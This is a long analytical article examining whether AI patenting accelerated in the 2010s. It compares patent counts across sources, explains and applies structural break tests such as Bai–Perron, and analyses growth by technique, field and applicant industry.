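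Growth in a broad count can also speed up even if none of its parts grows any faster, just as it can in a world total. After ten years in this example, the fast-growing group has about 6,200 patents and the rest about 11,000. The broad count is then growing by 8.5% a year, more than twice its original rate.

Fang and colleagues report a "particularly strong acceleration after the mid-2010s". They count patents by grant year, so the applications behind that acceleration were filed some years earlier, perhaps from 2012 or 2013 onwards. This is late enough for deep learning to have contributed. But the effect just described could explain some of the acceleration, and a broad count alone can't show how much.

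They also say their classifier is far more accurate than the US office's, with a precision of 97.0% against 40.5%. But the 40.5% was measured on difficult documents that examiners judged by hand, and the 97.0% on much easier examples set aside from the training data. The new classifier may still be better, but these figures don't show by how much.

### The 1980s and 1990s

AI had earlier periods of enthusiasm. In the 1980s many companies invested in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. WIPO classifies these under logic programming, and scientific papers in that category rose from 208 in 1982 to 2,986 in 1985. Papers on fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth between true and false, became common around 1991. The first AI patent filings came in Japan in the early 1980s.

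WIPO describes a steady rate of filing for both expert systems and fuzzy logic since the late 1980s, with a moderate rise in the 2010s to between 1,500 and 2,000 filings in 2015 and 2016. Total AI patenting has grown since the early 1980s, and WIPO reports no reversal. If patenting had followed the enthusiasm for AI, it would instead have peaked around 1990 and then fallen. Neural network patents may have had a small peak around then, but WIPO's published chart for them begins in 1996.

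Growth in the 1990s casts more doubt on the idea that the 2010s were exceptional. In the comparison by Hötte and colleagues, US AI patents grew slightly faster in the 2010s than in the 1990s under two of the four definitions, and much more slowly under the other two. Under all four, growth was slower in the 2000s than in either of those decades. The Damioli series begins in 2000, at the start of that slow period, so some of the speed-up it records may have been a return to an earlier pace.

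The 1990s started from far smaller numbers, though, and a small field can grow by 20% a year with a few hundred extra patents. In absolute terms, AI patenting was far lower before 2010 than afterward. WIPO found nearly 340,000 AI patent families. About 160,000 of them were published before 2013, over more than half a century, and more than a third as many were published in 2017 alone.

### From 2017 to 2025

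The data in WIPO's 2019 report end when growth was fastest, so checking whether patenting later sped up again requires combining series that use different definitions. Stanford HAI counts 3,866 AI patents granted worldwide in 2010 and 131,121 in 2024, an average increase of 29% a year. About three quarters of the 2024 grants were Chinese. IFI CLAIMS, a company that sells patent data, counts 107,279 grants worldwide for 2025 in *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026). IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026) also gives the company's growth rates for applications and grants over the past ten years.

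Patents for generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, are counted separately. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* updates a 2024 report on the subject.

| Series | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All AI, published families (WIPO) | 2006–2011 | 8% |
| All AI, published families (WIPO) | 2011–2017 | 28% |
| All AI, applications (IPWatchdog) | past decade | 29% |
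| All AI, grants (IPWatchdog) | past decade | 35% |
| All AI, grants (IFI CLAIMS) | 2022–2025 | 22% |
| All AI, grants (Stanford HAI) | 2010–2024 | 29% |
| All AI, grants (Stanford HAI) | 2023–2024 | 8% |
| Generative AI, published families (WIPO) | 2017–2023 | 45% |
| Generative AI, published families (WIPO) | 2024–2025 | 100% |

For AI as a whole, these figures show no second acceleration as large as the one in the early 2010s. Published families grew by 28% a year between 2011 and 2017, and applications have grown by 29% a year over the past decade. The definitions differ, but a change as large as the one around 2011, when the growth rate more than tripled, should still be visible. At a steady 29% a year, patenting grows almost thirteenfold in ten years, so the number of patents has increased far more in the 2020s than it did in the early 2010s.

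Growth in AI patent grants has slowed recently, averaging 35% a year over ten years but only 22% a year in the last three, which implies about 41% a year in the first seven. In the United States, the latest count of AI grants was about 7% lower than in 2023, according to IFI CLAIMS. Grant counts are not truncated in the usual sense, because a grant is public from the day the office issues it, but patents granted in 2025 come from applications filed several years earlier. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence about current inventive activity. For the same reason, the 41% growth up to 2022 partly reflects filings in the mid-2010s and is not evidence of a separate boom.

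Patenting in generative AI did accelerate. The number of published patent families grew by about 45% a year between 2017 and 2023, then doubled from 18,862 in 2024 to 37,808 in 2025. The 2025 figure was two thirds of the 2017 total for all of AI. Applications also rose in agentic AI, another recent category, which covers systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. IPWatchdog reports increases of 59% in the latest year and 137% over two years.

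These categories are still too small to change the total much. By the same company's count, generative AI accounts for 16% of AI patenting and agentic AI for 15%, and an invention may well belong to both. Some relabelling is also likely, since a company that would have called its product a "virtual assistant" in 2019 has good reason to call it an "agent" now.

WIPO links the doubling to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. The timing fits, since applications are usually published 18 months after filing, and most of the families published in 2025 would therefore have been filed between mid-2023 and mid-2024.

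## Do statistical tests find a break, and in which year?

Growth rates and charts suggest turning points in the mid-2000s, around 2010 to 2012, and in 2015. A break test replaces judgement with a fixed rule. It finds the date at which splitting a series most improves the fit, then checks whether chance alone could explain the improvement. Of the studies discussed so far, only Guidetti and colleagues ran such a test on AI patents. Their text dates the breaks in core AI to around 2010 and 2011, but their results table puts most of them in 2015.

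### How the Bai–Perron test works

The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published the method in 1998. For a single break, it goes like this:

1. Decide what to fit to each part of the series. The simplest choice is a constant, such as an average growth rate. A straight trend line is another.
2. Fit that model to the whole series, square the gap between model and data in each year, and add up the squares. The sum is the squared error without a break.
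3. Split the series at the earliest date allowed, fit each part separately, and add up the squared errors of both parts.
4. Do the same for every other allowed date.
5. Keep the date with the smallest squared error.
6. Check whether the error fell by enough to count as evidence of a break.

The final check is necessary because two averages always fit at least as well as one, even in a series with no break. The usual measure of improvement is the F statistic:

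F = [(*E*₀ − *E*₁) ÷ *k*] ÷ [*E*₁ ÷ (*n* − 2*k*)]

Here *E*₀ is the squared error without a break, *E*₁ is the squared error with one, *n* is the number of observations, and *k* is the number of quantities fitted to each side of the break (one for a constant, two for a line). F is large when allowing a break removes a lot of error compared with what remains.

The F value needed to detect a break depends on how the researcher chose the date. A researcher might choose 2013 in advance, as the first year in which AlexNet could have affected patents. The test for a break at a date chosen in advance is the Chow test, which uses ordinary F tables. But a researcher who searches for the best date takes the highest of many F values, which is often large by chance. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021), a guide to software for the statistics program Stata, therefore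 recommends the Chow test only for known dates. For unknown dates it uses the highest F over all permitted dates, which has stricter critical values. With one constant in each part and a large sample, this F has to exceed about 8.6 to be significant at the 5% level, while a value between 4 and 5 is usually enough for a date chosen in advance.

Not all software makes this correction. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* (2026) describes a toolkit that runs a Chow test at every candidate date and compares each result with the ordinary F distribution, so it will report breaks too often.

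The researcher also has to set a minimum length for each part, which statisticians call trimming. Without a minimum, the test could treat one odd year at the end of the series as its own part, because a constant fits a single year perfectly. A common minimum, and the toolkit's default, is 15% of the series, or nearly six years in a series of 39. If the data end in 2018, the test then can't find a change in growth rate that starts after 2013, even if one occurred.

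The procedure looks for several breaks by trying every permitted combination of dates. With 39 years of data and at least six years in each segment, there are 28 possible dates for one break and 253 possible pairs for two. The researcher then checks whether each additional break reduces the error enough to justify keeping it.

### A worked test

Damioli and colleagues published yearly counts of AI patent families but didn't test them for breaks. The test below is a new calculation from their counts. It divides annual growth from 2001 to 2015 into periods and fits a constant growth rate to each. Each period must last at least three years, which is 15% of the 15 observations, rounded up. Growth is measured in natural logarithms, so a value of 0.10 corresponds to about 10.5% a year.

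Without a break, log growth averages 0.119 and the squared error is 0.105. With one break, the results are:

| New growth rate starts in | Log growth before | Log growth from then on | Squared error | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 0.053 | 0.136 | 0.088 | 2.5 |
| 2005 | 0.046 | 0.146 | 0.075 | 5.1 |
| 2006 | 0.061 | 0.149 | 0.079 | 4.2 |
| 2007 | 0.070 | 0.153 | 0.080 | 4.0 |
| 2008 | 0.070 | 0.163 | 0.072 | 5.8 |
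| 2009 | 0.080 | 0.164 | 0.079 | 4.3 |
| **2010** | **0.078** | **0.181** | **0.067** | **7.4** |
| 2011 | 0.086 | 0.187 | 0.071 | 6.3 |
| 2012 | 0.094 | 0.190 | 0.078 | 4.5 |
| 2013 | 0.104 | 0.180 | 0.091 | 2.0 |

The best date is 2010, when average growth goes from about 8% to about 20% a year. For that date,

F = (0.1047 − 0.0667) ÷ (0.0667 ÷ 13) = 7.4.

The test statistic for 2010 would be significant at the 5% level if that year had been chosen in advance, because the ordinary critical value for a series of this length is 4.7. When the year is found by searching, the 5% threshold rises to 8.6, which the statistic does not reach, though it does pass the 10% threshold of about 7. Both search thresholds assume a large sample, so they are only rough guides with 15 observations.

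The only date a researcher could reasonably have fixed in advance is 2013, the earliest plausible date for an AlexNet effect. A shift in that year has an F of 2.0, the lowest of the ten. This counts against a sudden jump in growth straight after AlexNet, but it doesn't rule out a slower effect that only became large in 2015.

The best date is also fragile:

| Growth data used | Best date | F |
|---|---|---|
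| 2001–2014 | 2005 | 6.8 |
| 2001–2015 | 2010 | 7.4 |
| 2001–2016 | 2005, with 2010 almost level | 3.4 |
| 2001–2015, no minimum length | 2015 | 13.2 |

Dropping a single year moves the break from 2010 to 2005. Adding 2016, which has incomplete filing data, cuts the F statistic by more than half, so missing filings can hide a break as well as create an apparent slump. If periods can be any length, the test treats 2015 as a separate period. The high F statistic then shows only that 2015 was unusual, because one year can't establish a lasting change.

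As described earlier, the same counts showed two accelerations, one in the mid-2000s and one after 2010. A test that allows two breaks places them in 2005 and 2010, but adding the second break lowers the squared error only from 0.067 to 0.059 (F = 1.6). Both accelerations may be real, but 15 observations are too few to establish them.

A gradual acceleration fits slightly better than any single break. The best estimate is that log growth rises by 0.012 each year, with a squared error of 0.062. This model doesn't require a search for a break date, so the ordinary threshold of 4.7 applies, and its F statistic of 8.9 is well above that. The counts up to 2015 are therefore better evidence that growth increased than that it increased at a particular date. Without 2015, however, the F statistic for a gradual acceleration falls to 4.4, just short of significance, and a break in 2005 fits better.

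### What Guidetti and colleagues tested

Guidetti and colleagues had a much longer series, from 1980 to 2018. They sorted patent families into three groups:

| Group | Families |
|---|---|
| Core AI | 257,680 |
| Traditional robots | 50,733 |
| AI-enhanced robots | 7,626 |

The definition of core AI relies on CPC codes from lists by WIPO and the UK's Intellectual Property Office. These include codes for drones, automatic parking, lane keeping and cruise control, which a patent can have without involving any machine learning. Most of these codes belong to section B, operations and transport. Cheap camera drones came onto the market in the early 2010s, so a break in section B around that time might reflect drones more than deep learning.

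The count may be incomplete even though the list is broad. It includes more than 25,000 AI applications filed in 2018, whereas WIPO found about twice as many AI patent families published in 2017. If the method misses a growing share of AI patents, it understates growth in the 2010s.

The search for robot patents used the CPC code for manipulators and phrases such as "industrial robot" and "robot system". A program then scanned the titles and abstracts of these patents for AI terms and classified a robot as AI-enhanced if it found at least one. The terms include "neural network" and reinforcement learning methods such as Q-learning, but also "smart", "cloud", "Internet of Things" and "virtual reality". A factory robot would therefore count as AI-enhanced if its patent abstract mentioned storing data in the cloud. Hardly anyone used "cloud" in that sense before the late 2000s, so new vocabulary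 may account for part of the steep rise in AI-enhanced robots after 2010.

This group is also very small, averaging fewer than 200 families a year, most of them filed late in the period. Each CPC section therefore has only a handful of families in the early years, when a few extra filings could double the count.

They then ran the Bai–Perron test on each group in seven CPC sections, 21 series in all. They left out sections C (chemistry and metallurgy) and D (textiles and paper) because they expected AI and robots to appear mainly in the others. Their statement that breaks cluster "across most technological sections" therefore doesn't cover those two.

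### One table, two readings

The results table has one column of dates for each group, but the column headings don't match the groups given in the text. Each row below represents one column, with its printed heading and the heading that would match the text.

| Printed heading | Heading that fits the text | A (human necessities) | B (operations, transport) | E (construction) | F (mechanical engineering) | G (physics) | H (electricity) | Y (new technologies) |
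|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enhanced robots | Core AI | 2010 | 2010 | 2010 | 2010 | 2010 | 2010 | 2006, 2010 |
| Traditional robots | AI-enhanced robots | 2005, 2011, 2015 | 2011, 2015 | 2015 | 2011 | 2011, 2015 | 2002, 2011, 2015 | 2005, 2010 |
| Core AI | Traditional robots | 2005, 2015 | 2011, 2015 | 2011 | 1991, 2015 | 1999, 2015 | 1999, 2015 | 1988, 1997 |

If the printed headings are right, core AI has a break in 2015 in five sections and in 2011 in sections B and E. It also has several much earlier breaks, but section Y has none after 1997. If the text is right, core AI has a break in 2010 in all seven sections and another in 2006 in section Y.

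Deep learning could have caused breaks in 2015 but not in 2010, so the two readings support opposite conclusions about it.

The table's headings seem to be over the wrong columns, because they don't match the text. The text gives breaks for traditional robots in 1991 in mechanical engineering, 1999 in physics and electricity, and 1988 and 1997 in section Y, but the table lists all of these dates under core AI. For section Y, the text also gives 2006 and 2010 for AI, and 2005 and 2010 for AI-enhanced robots. Moving every heading by one column makes the table match the text on all of these dates, which would be unlikely if the headings were correct.

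The resulting column order also matches the order of the three groups in Guidetti and colleagues' table of breaks by country. Their conclusion that AI-enhanced robots follow the timing of core AI more closely than that of traditional robots also depends on following the text rather than the printed headings. Under the printed headings, the 2010 breaks in AI-enhanced robots are closer to the 2011 breaks in traditional robots than to the 2015 breaks in core AI.

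Some of their other findings support the printed headings. They describe patenting in AI-enhanced robots as modest and volatile until a steep rise from around 2010, which should produce the kind of column printed for that group. They also report that core AI grew earlier in physics and electricity than in other sections. Under the printed headings, both of these sections have an early break, in 1999, while under the text's reading every section breaks in the same year. When they split core AI by country, they find breaks in 2014 or 2015 in the United States, China, Europe and Japan, and none in 2010.

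An error in the headings is still the more likely explanation, because it explains all the conflicting dates. But the country results are hard to reconcile with a 2010 break in every section, so 2010 isn't a reliable date for core AI either.

The study has since appeared in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Its abstract there repeats that "structural breaks occur predominantly after 2010", but this doesn't help in choosing between the readings, because moving the headings doesn't change the dates. Of the 35 dates in the table, 17 are later than 2010 and eight are 2010 itself, so "predominantly" is correct only if "after 2010" includes 2010. The University of Bologna's repository has embargoed the accepted manuscript until September 2028. The three economists could settle the matter most simply by publishing their annual counts.

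### Steady growth can produce a break in 2011

Even with the right headings, the dates would be hard to interpret, because Guidetti and colleagues don't specify whether they fitted flat levels or trend lines to each part of the series, or whether they used annual filings, accumulated patents or growth rates.

The invented technology from earlier, which grows by exactly 15% a year, shows how much this matters. With data from 1980 to 2018, the search for a single break gives these results:

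| Data | Fitted to each part | Best date | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patents | Flat level | 2011 | 131 |
| Logarithm of the number | Flat level | 1999 or 2000 | 111 |
| Logarithm of the number | Trend line | No break | – |
| Annual log growth | Constant | No break | – |

Two flat levels fit a rising series far better than one does, so the F statistic is very large even when there is no real break. In the raw numbers, the false break comes late in the period because most of the patents do too. It falls in 2009 if patents grow by 10% a year and in 2013 if they grow by 20%. A test of this kind would therefore find a highly significant break around 2010 in almost any technology that had grown quickly and steadily since 1980.

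Guidetti and colleagues used logarithms in their other tests on the CPC sections, and may well have done so here. If so, fitting flat levels would produce a single false break in the middle of the period. One column of their table has breaks in 1999 for both physics and electricity, and 1999 is the midpoint of 1980 to 2018. That may be a coincidence, but we would need a description of the fitted model to rule out that flat levels produced these breaks.

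Another problem is that the study's charts by section show patent stocks, a term that usually means all patents filed so far. A stock reacts slowly to a change in filings, so a test on stocks could easily date the break several years late. Suppose that filings have always grown by 15% a year and grow by 30% a year from 2011 onwards. The stock then grows by 17% in 2011 and by 24% in 2015, so after five years its growth rate has moved little more than halfway from 15% to 30%.

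### Too few years after 2015

A break in 2015 is very close to the end of the data. It leaves four years at the new growth rate if 2015 is the first year of that rate, and only three if 2015 is the last year of the old one. Both conventions exist. The toolkit in *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* uses the second, so a break that it dates to 2010 takes effect in 2011. Guidetti and colleagues don't specify which they follow, so every date in their table is uncertain by a year, in addition to any statistical error.

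With the common requirement that at least 15% of the series fall on each side of a break, the test could not have found a break in 2015 in a 39-year series. The study must have allowed shorter segments, or some of its series must start later than 1980. Allowing shorter segments is legitimate, but the test then covers more possible break dates and so requires a higher F value. The study reports neither the minimum segment length nor the F values.

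Three or four years are also too few to measure a growth rate well. In the counts from Damioli and colleagues, growth typically differs from its average by about 7 percentage points in a given year. If growth in core AI patenting varies as much, its average has a margin of error of about 7 points either way over four years and 8 over three. Only a large increase would be detectable, and a couple of exceptional years would look the same as a lasting change.

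The Bai–Perron method can also give a margin of error for the date itself, but the study doesn't report one.

### Wandering series and false breaks

Break tests can also give wrong results because of how a series responds to shocks. After an unusually good year, some series return to their old trend line. In others the effect is permanent, and statisticians say these series have a unit root.

If a fair coin toss decided whether AI patenting grew by 5% or 25% each year, the chance of at least one run of five fast years in 38 years would be about 45%. Such a run would leave the number of patents about 55% higher than average growth would have, and later growth would not tend to reverse the gain. On a logarithmic chart, the line would steepen and then continue from a higher level, which could look like a break even though the odds of a fast year never changed.

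Luis Nunes, Chung-Ming Kuan and Paul Newbold showed in 1995 that break tests on such series tend to find breaks that don't exist, and Bai proved why in 1998. The problem arises when researchers test the level of the series and treat its wandering as short-lived noise, and more data doesn't fix it. The worked test above uses growth rates to avoid this problem, because in the coin example they are independent from year to year.

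The warning applies to the patent data. Guidetti and colleagues ran two standard tests on the logarithms of their series and concluded that the sections they could test have unit roots. In mechanical engineering, physics and electricity, the best model was a random walk, in which each year's growth is unrelated to the previous year's. If they applied the break test to the levels of these series, some of the breaks may be false.

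That model also fits poorly with a large, lasting change in growth. If growth had doubled in 2010, it would have been faster in most years after 2010 than in most years before, so a fast year would usually have followed another fast year. The model has no such pattern. But with only 38 growth rates per series, the method used to choose the model could miss a moderate shift.

Conversely, Perron showed in 1989 that the standard test can find a unit root in a series that really has a steady trend and one break, because the test treats the break as another permanent shock. A real acceleration in AI patenting could therefore have produced the unit roots that the study reports, in which case they wouldn't be a reason to doubt the breaks.

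The Zivot–Andrews test compares these cases directly, whereas running the two kinds of test one after the other can't separate them. It tests whether the data fit a wandering series without a break better than a steady trend with one break at an unknown date. *LLM-Augmented Changepoint Detection* requires at least 20 observations for this test, so a 39-year series is long enough, but the 16 reliable years from Damioli and colleagues are too few.

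The study reports that the series for Section E, construction, was too short for the unit-root tests. Its results table still lists a break date for the section in all three groups, but a series that short is a weak basis for dating a break.

### What a better test would need

More years of data would improve the tests most. Nearly all applications filed by the end of 2023 are now public, so a new test could cover 1980 to 2023. A growth rate that began in 2015 would then have nine years of data, more than the seven required if each segment must contain at least 15% of the series. Breaks in 2010 and 2015 would also be easier to tell apart, because the years between them would be further from the end of the series.

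Testing the sections together would help too. Guidetti and colleagues tested each series separately and then compared the dates. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), a survey, cites methods that test for a break common to several series. If the series do share a break, such a method can date it more precisely than a test of any single series can. A joint test would have to account for the many AI patents that belong to more than one section.

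## Did all technology classes speed up together?

"Technology class" can mean a technique, a field of application or an industry. A patent on a camera system that spots pedestrians uses the technique of computer vision in the field of transport, and its industry is car manufacturing if Toyota files it or software if Google does. AI patenting can speed up in every class in one of these senses but not in the others. If carmakers, software firms and universities all began to file far more vision patents, there would be a break in every industry but in only one technique. The CPC sections that Guidetti and colleagues tested for break dates mix techniques with fields, so their results can't distinguish these cases.

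### Techniques

The US patent office's dataset divides AI into eight technologies. Pairolero and colleagues report how often the original classifier and the 2023 update agree on each one, and the size of each technology under both versions can be calculated from those figures. The table covers US documents published from 1976 to 2020.

| Technology | Original classifier | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
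| Planning and control | 932,000 | 929,000 |
| Knowledge processing | 863,000 | 617,000 |
| AI hardware | 485,000 | 920,000 |
| Vision | 398,000 | 660,000 |
| Machine learning | 196,000 | 293,000 |
| Natural language processing | 157,000 | 358,000 |
| Speech | 92,000 | 142,000 |
| Evolutionary computation | 49,000 | 166,000 |
| Any AI | 1,515,000 | 2,296,000 |

Planning and control, which covers systems that make plans to reach a goal, is the largest technology in both versions. Knowledge processing, which covers ways to store facts and derive new ones from them, ranks second in the original and fourth in the update. The update's hardware figure is doubtful because hardware was the only technology on which the update did worse than the original when the team checked documents by hand.

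The document counts for the eight technologies in the original add up to 3.2 million, more than twice the number of AI documents, so the average document counts towards more than two technologies. Their yearly series therefore overlap, like those of the CPC sections.

These totals don't show when each technology sped up. The yearly count for AI as a whole doesn't help much either, because it can hide a boom in machine learning. The original classifier finds a roughly constant number of AI documents published each year between 2015 and 2018, and the update finds only a slight increase.

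WIPO counted filings worldwide by technique and found that the boom was far from general. Between 2013 and 2016, filings on neural networks grew by 46% a year, to 6,506, while filings on machine learning as a whole grew by 28% a year. Filings on deep learning rose from 118 to 2,399 over the same period, but those on expert systems and fuzzy logic grew only moderately.

D'Alessandro found that patents on learning and symbolic systems overtook those on robotics and autonomous systems between 2013 and 2015, while WIPO found that robotics was one of the fastest-growing areas of AI, at about 55% a year. Both findings can be true because the two sources count different robot patents. D'Alessandro's robotics group includes ordinary factory robots, such as those that weld car bodies or move silicon wafers, whereas WIPO counts a robot patent only if it also qualifies as AI. WIPO's category is closer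 to the patents that D'Alessandro places in both groups, which more than tripled within five years. Both sources therefore suggest that AI spread quickly into robotics, but neither shows that robotics as a whole grew that fast.

### Fields of application

WIPO published filing counts for several fields. It classes robotics and control methods (which manage devices such as robotic arms) as functions of AI, not fields, but they belong in the same comparison.

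| Area | AI filings, 2013 | AI filings, 2016 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 622 | 2,272 | 55% |
| Control methods | 193 | 698 | 55% |
| Transport | 3,738 | 8,764 | 33% |
| Telecommunications | 3,625 | 6,684 | 23% |
| Life and medical sciences | 2,942 | 4,112 | 12% |
| Personal devices and computing | 2,915 | 3,977 | 11% |
| All patents, AI or not | – | – | 10% |

Several smaller fields also grew quickly: smart cities by 47% a year, agriculture by 32%, computing in government by 30%, and banking and finance by 28%. Within transport, aerospace grew by 67% and autonomous vehicles by 42%.

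AI patenting in medicine and personal devices grew only slightly faster than patenting in general. Robotics and control had the highest growth rates, partly because they started from few patents. Together, the two fields added about 2,200 filings between 2013 and 2016, while transport added 5,000.

However, a growth rate for a single period can't show whether a field changed pace. AI in medicine would have accelerated if it had grown by 5% a year before 2013, and slowed down if it had grown by 20%.

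WIPO also reports that transport's share of AI applications rose from 20% in 2006 to a third in 2016. The one-third figure probably covers only patents that name a field, since WIPO puts transport at 19% of all AI patents for 2013 to 2016. The rise means that transport grew on average about 7% a year faster than the other fields over those ten years. Two dates aren't enough to tell whether it pulled ahead steadily or only near the end.

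### Which fields changed pace?

*Mapping technological innovation dynamics in artificial intelligence domains* (Liu, Shapira and colleagues, 2021) covers a longer period, using a worldwide patent search that combined keywords and codes. It gives the share of AI applications in each class of the International Patent Classification, a relative of the CPC, for 1991–1999, 2000–2009 and 2010–2019. The shares and class totals imply about 33,000 AI applications in the first period, 61,000 in the second and 266,000 in the third.

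We can use these figures to calculate how many times larger each class became from one decade to the next. The table compares average filings per year because the first period has only nine years.

| Class | 1990s to 2000s | 2000s to 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Control of movement and other physical variables, including self-driving | × 1.4 | × 15 |
| Recognition of images and other data | × 2.4 | × 12 |
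| Robot arms and other manipulators | × 2.4 | × 9.1 |
| Computing models, including neural networks | × 1.2 | × 8.5 |
| Image processing | × 1.2 | × 7.4 |
| Business and administrative systems | × 3.6 | × 5.3 |
| Medical diagnosis and surgery | × 4.6 | × 4.6 |
| Analysis of materials | × 3.4 | × 3.1 |
| Speech | × 2.0 | × 2.5 |
| Telephony | × 3.5 | × 1.8 |
| All AI | × 1.6 | × 4.4 |

Growth in AI patenting sped up greatly in classes that deal with images, robots and moving machines. It hardly sped up in speech, even though deep networks had their first commercial successes there. Growth slowed in telephony, while AI patenting in medical diagnosis grew by the same factor in both intervals, although it started from only about 600 applications in the 1990s.

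The search automatically counts patents with certain codes for self-guiding vehicles, so part of the rise in the first row may come from vehicles that don't learn from data. The table leaves out healthcare informatics, a recently created class that took in many medical AI patents. Adding it to medical diagnosis would change the factors for medicine to at most 4.8 and 7.1, a modest acceleration.

Figures for whole decades are too coarse to show whether a break came in 2010 or 2015. But Liu and colleagues also found that total AI applications grew by 30% a year from 2011 to 2018 and by 48% a year from 2015 to 2018, which implies growth of only about 18% a year from 2011 to 2015. So much of the increase in the fastest-growing classes probably came after 2015.

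### The spread to new fields

AI could also have become more general by appearing in fields that had no AI patents before. The US patent office found in a 2020 report that AI patents appeared in about 10% of its technology groupings in 1976, 35% in 2002 and just over 42% in 2018, as summarised in Inside Global Tech's *AI Update USPTO Releases Report on Growth of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2021).

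Most of AI's spread into new groupings came well before deep learning. The share of groupings that AI had entered rose by almost one percentage point a year up to 2002 and by less than half a point a year after that. The spread may have sped up late in the second period, but even if AI had entered no new groupings between 2002 and 2010, the rate after 2010 would have been 0.9 points a year, no faster than before 2002.

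This is consistent with the rapid growth in AI patents, because a grouping counts the same whether it contains three AI patents or three thousand. Patenting can grow rapidly in fields that have long had AI patents without changing the figure.

Planning and control spread fastest, along with knowledge processing. Machine learning, vision and AI hardware spread more slowly, each reaching between 17% and 20% of groupings. Speech, natural language processing and evolutionary computation each rose from around 5% in 2002 to between 6% and 10%. So deep learning did not transform most of the kinds of AI that spread most widely.

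### Chemistry, biotechnology and climate technology

Most of the classes above deal with computers, pictures or machines. The most detailed evidence for other fields comes from Bosworth and Cardenas Rubio (2026), *AI Skills for Life and Work*, a study for the UK government. They searched the descriptions of US patent applications from 2014 to 2023 for 41 AI terms and found that the AI share of all applications rose from 5.2% to 20.3%. They began in 2014 because a change of classification system had disrupted the 2013 data, so their figures show how unevenly AI spread afterwards, but not whether there was a break in the early 2010s.

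The number of AI applications in their data grew by 14% a year from 2014 to 2017, by 28% a year from 2017 to 2020, and by 14% a year again from 2020 to 2022. These seem to be publication years, since the 2023 count would otherwise be much lower. If so, the fastest growth was in inventions filed from roughly 2016 to 2019. Some of the growth may only be relabelling, because the search covers each application's whole description.

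AI's share varied widely between CPC sections. In the classes with continuous data, it averaged about 12% in section A (human necessities), 11% in B (operations and transport), 7% in C (chemistry and metallurgy), 7% in E (construction) and 4% in F (mechanical engineering). Bosworth and Cardenas Rubio found very little AI in textiles. Physics and electricity had far more AI patents than any other section.

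The differences between individual classes are even larger than these averages show. In section B, AI's share reached almost 45% in robot manipulators, vehicle control and railway signalling, but was below 5% in 29 other classes. In section C (chemistry), it was 24% for tests that involve enzymes or microorganisms, and below 5% in 26 of the 35 classes. A break in section B or C as a whole may therefore come from just two or three classes.

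The chemistry figures could also be too high or too low. Some AI work in chemistry and biology is counted under physics, because the CPC puts computational chemistry and bioinformatics in section G. In 2023, AI terms appeared in about 70% of applications in each of these two classes. Neither class had usable data before 2019, so their sudden appearance reflects a change in the classification, not when chemists started using AI.

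The search probably counts some genetics patents that have nothing to do with AI. In the class for microorganisms and genetic engineering, it found more than three times as many mentions of convolutional neural networks, a type used mainly for images, as of neural networks in general. The first count should not be higher, because the first phrase contains the second. A likely explanation is that the search also matched the abbreviation CNN, which can occur in DNA sequences, where C stands for cytosine and N for any base.

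AI patenting shows little sign of a boom in climate technology. AI's share of wind-turbine patents was still just under 10% in 2023. In electrolysis, which includes hydrogen production, the share fell between 2014 and 2023. These are only two classes, and the study doesn't use the CPC's climate tags, which belong to section Y. Guidetti and colleagues tested section Y and found no break there after 2010.

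### The applicants' industries

Damioli and colleagues classified AI patents by the applicant's main business. In the early 2000s, companies in information and communication technology (ICT) filed about 50% of AI patent families. By the mid-2010s their share had fallen to about 35%. The whole decline was in ICT manufacturing, which includes computers and electronics, while ICT services such as software and telecommunications stayed at about 11%. The share from other service industries rose from about 12% to 36%.

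A falling share doesn't mean fewer patents. Multiplying the shares by the total number of AI families gives the approximate growth of each industry between 2000–2005 and 2011–2016:

| Applicant's industry | Share, 2000–2005 | Share, 2011–2016 | AI families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 3% | 8% | × 10 |
| Trade | 3% | 6% | × 8 |
| Research and professional services | 7% | 11% | × 6 |
| ICT manufacturing | 35% | 25% | × 2.7 |
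| Machinery | 16% | 11% | × 2.6 |
| Transport equipment | 13% | 7% | × 2.0 |
| All industries | 100% | 100% | × 3.8 |

AI patenting at least doubled in every industry in the table. Growth was therefore more widespread across industries than across techniques, although patenting by universities and traders grew much faster than patenting by manufacturers.

Whether transport gained or lost share depends on whether it is counted as a field of application or as an industry. WIPO finds that transport gained share as a field of application between 2006 and 2016. In the data used by Damioli and colleagues, makers of transport equipment lost almost half their share of AI patents between 2000–2005 and 2011–2016. Both can be true if companies outside the car industry file many of the patents on vehicles. D'Alessandro's ranking of applicants supports this, because the leaders in patents that combine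 learning with robotics or autonomous systems include IBM, LG and Samsung, as well as young self-driving companies such as Waymo, Zoox and Argo AI. Part of the difference may also arise because Damioli and colleagues' data include too few American applicants.

The industries are less independent than they appear in the table because applicants from different industries file some patents jointly. Depending on how researchers count these patents, one invention can raise the totals for two industries. D'Alessandro linked 91% of AI families to an industry and examined those with applicants from more than one. For patents on learning and symbolic systems, a family with an applicant from one industry had, on average, a 25% chance of also having an applicant from ICT manufacturing and a 24% chance of also having one from ICT services.

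### Faster growth or a changing mix?

As shown earlier, total AI patenting can accelerate merely because its fast-growing parts make up more of it. Statisticians call this the between effect, and they call faster growth inside individual classes the within effect. In any year, total growth is the average of the classes' growth rates, weighted by their shares of patents at the start of the year. The change in total growth between two dates then splits into two parts:

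- **Within:** each class's old share × the change in its growth rate, added up over all classes.
- **Between:** the change in each class's share × its new growth rate, added up in the same way.

Here is an invented example with two groups of applicants:

| | Early share | Early growth | Late share | Late growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | 80% | 5% | 60% | 8% |
| Service firms | 20% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
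| Total | 100% | 10% | 100% | 16.8% |

Total growth rises by 6.8 percentage points, although manufacturers' growth rises by only three points and service firms' growth does not change. The within effect is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points, and the between effect is 0.2 × 30 − 0.2 × 8 = 4.4 points. Almost two thirds of the acceleration comes from the changing mix of firms.

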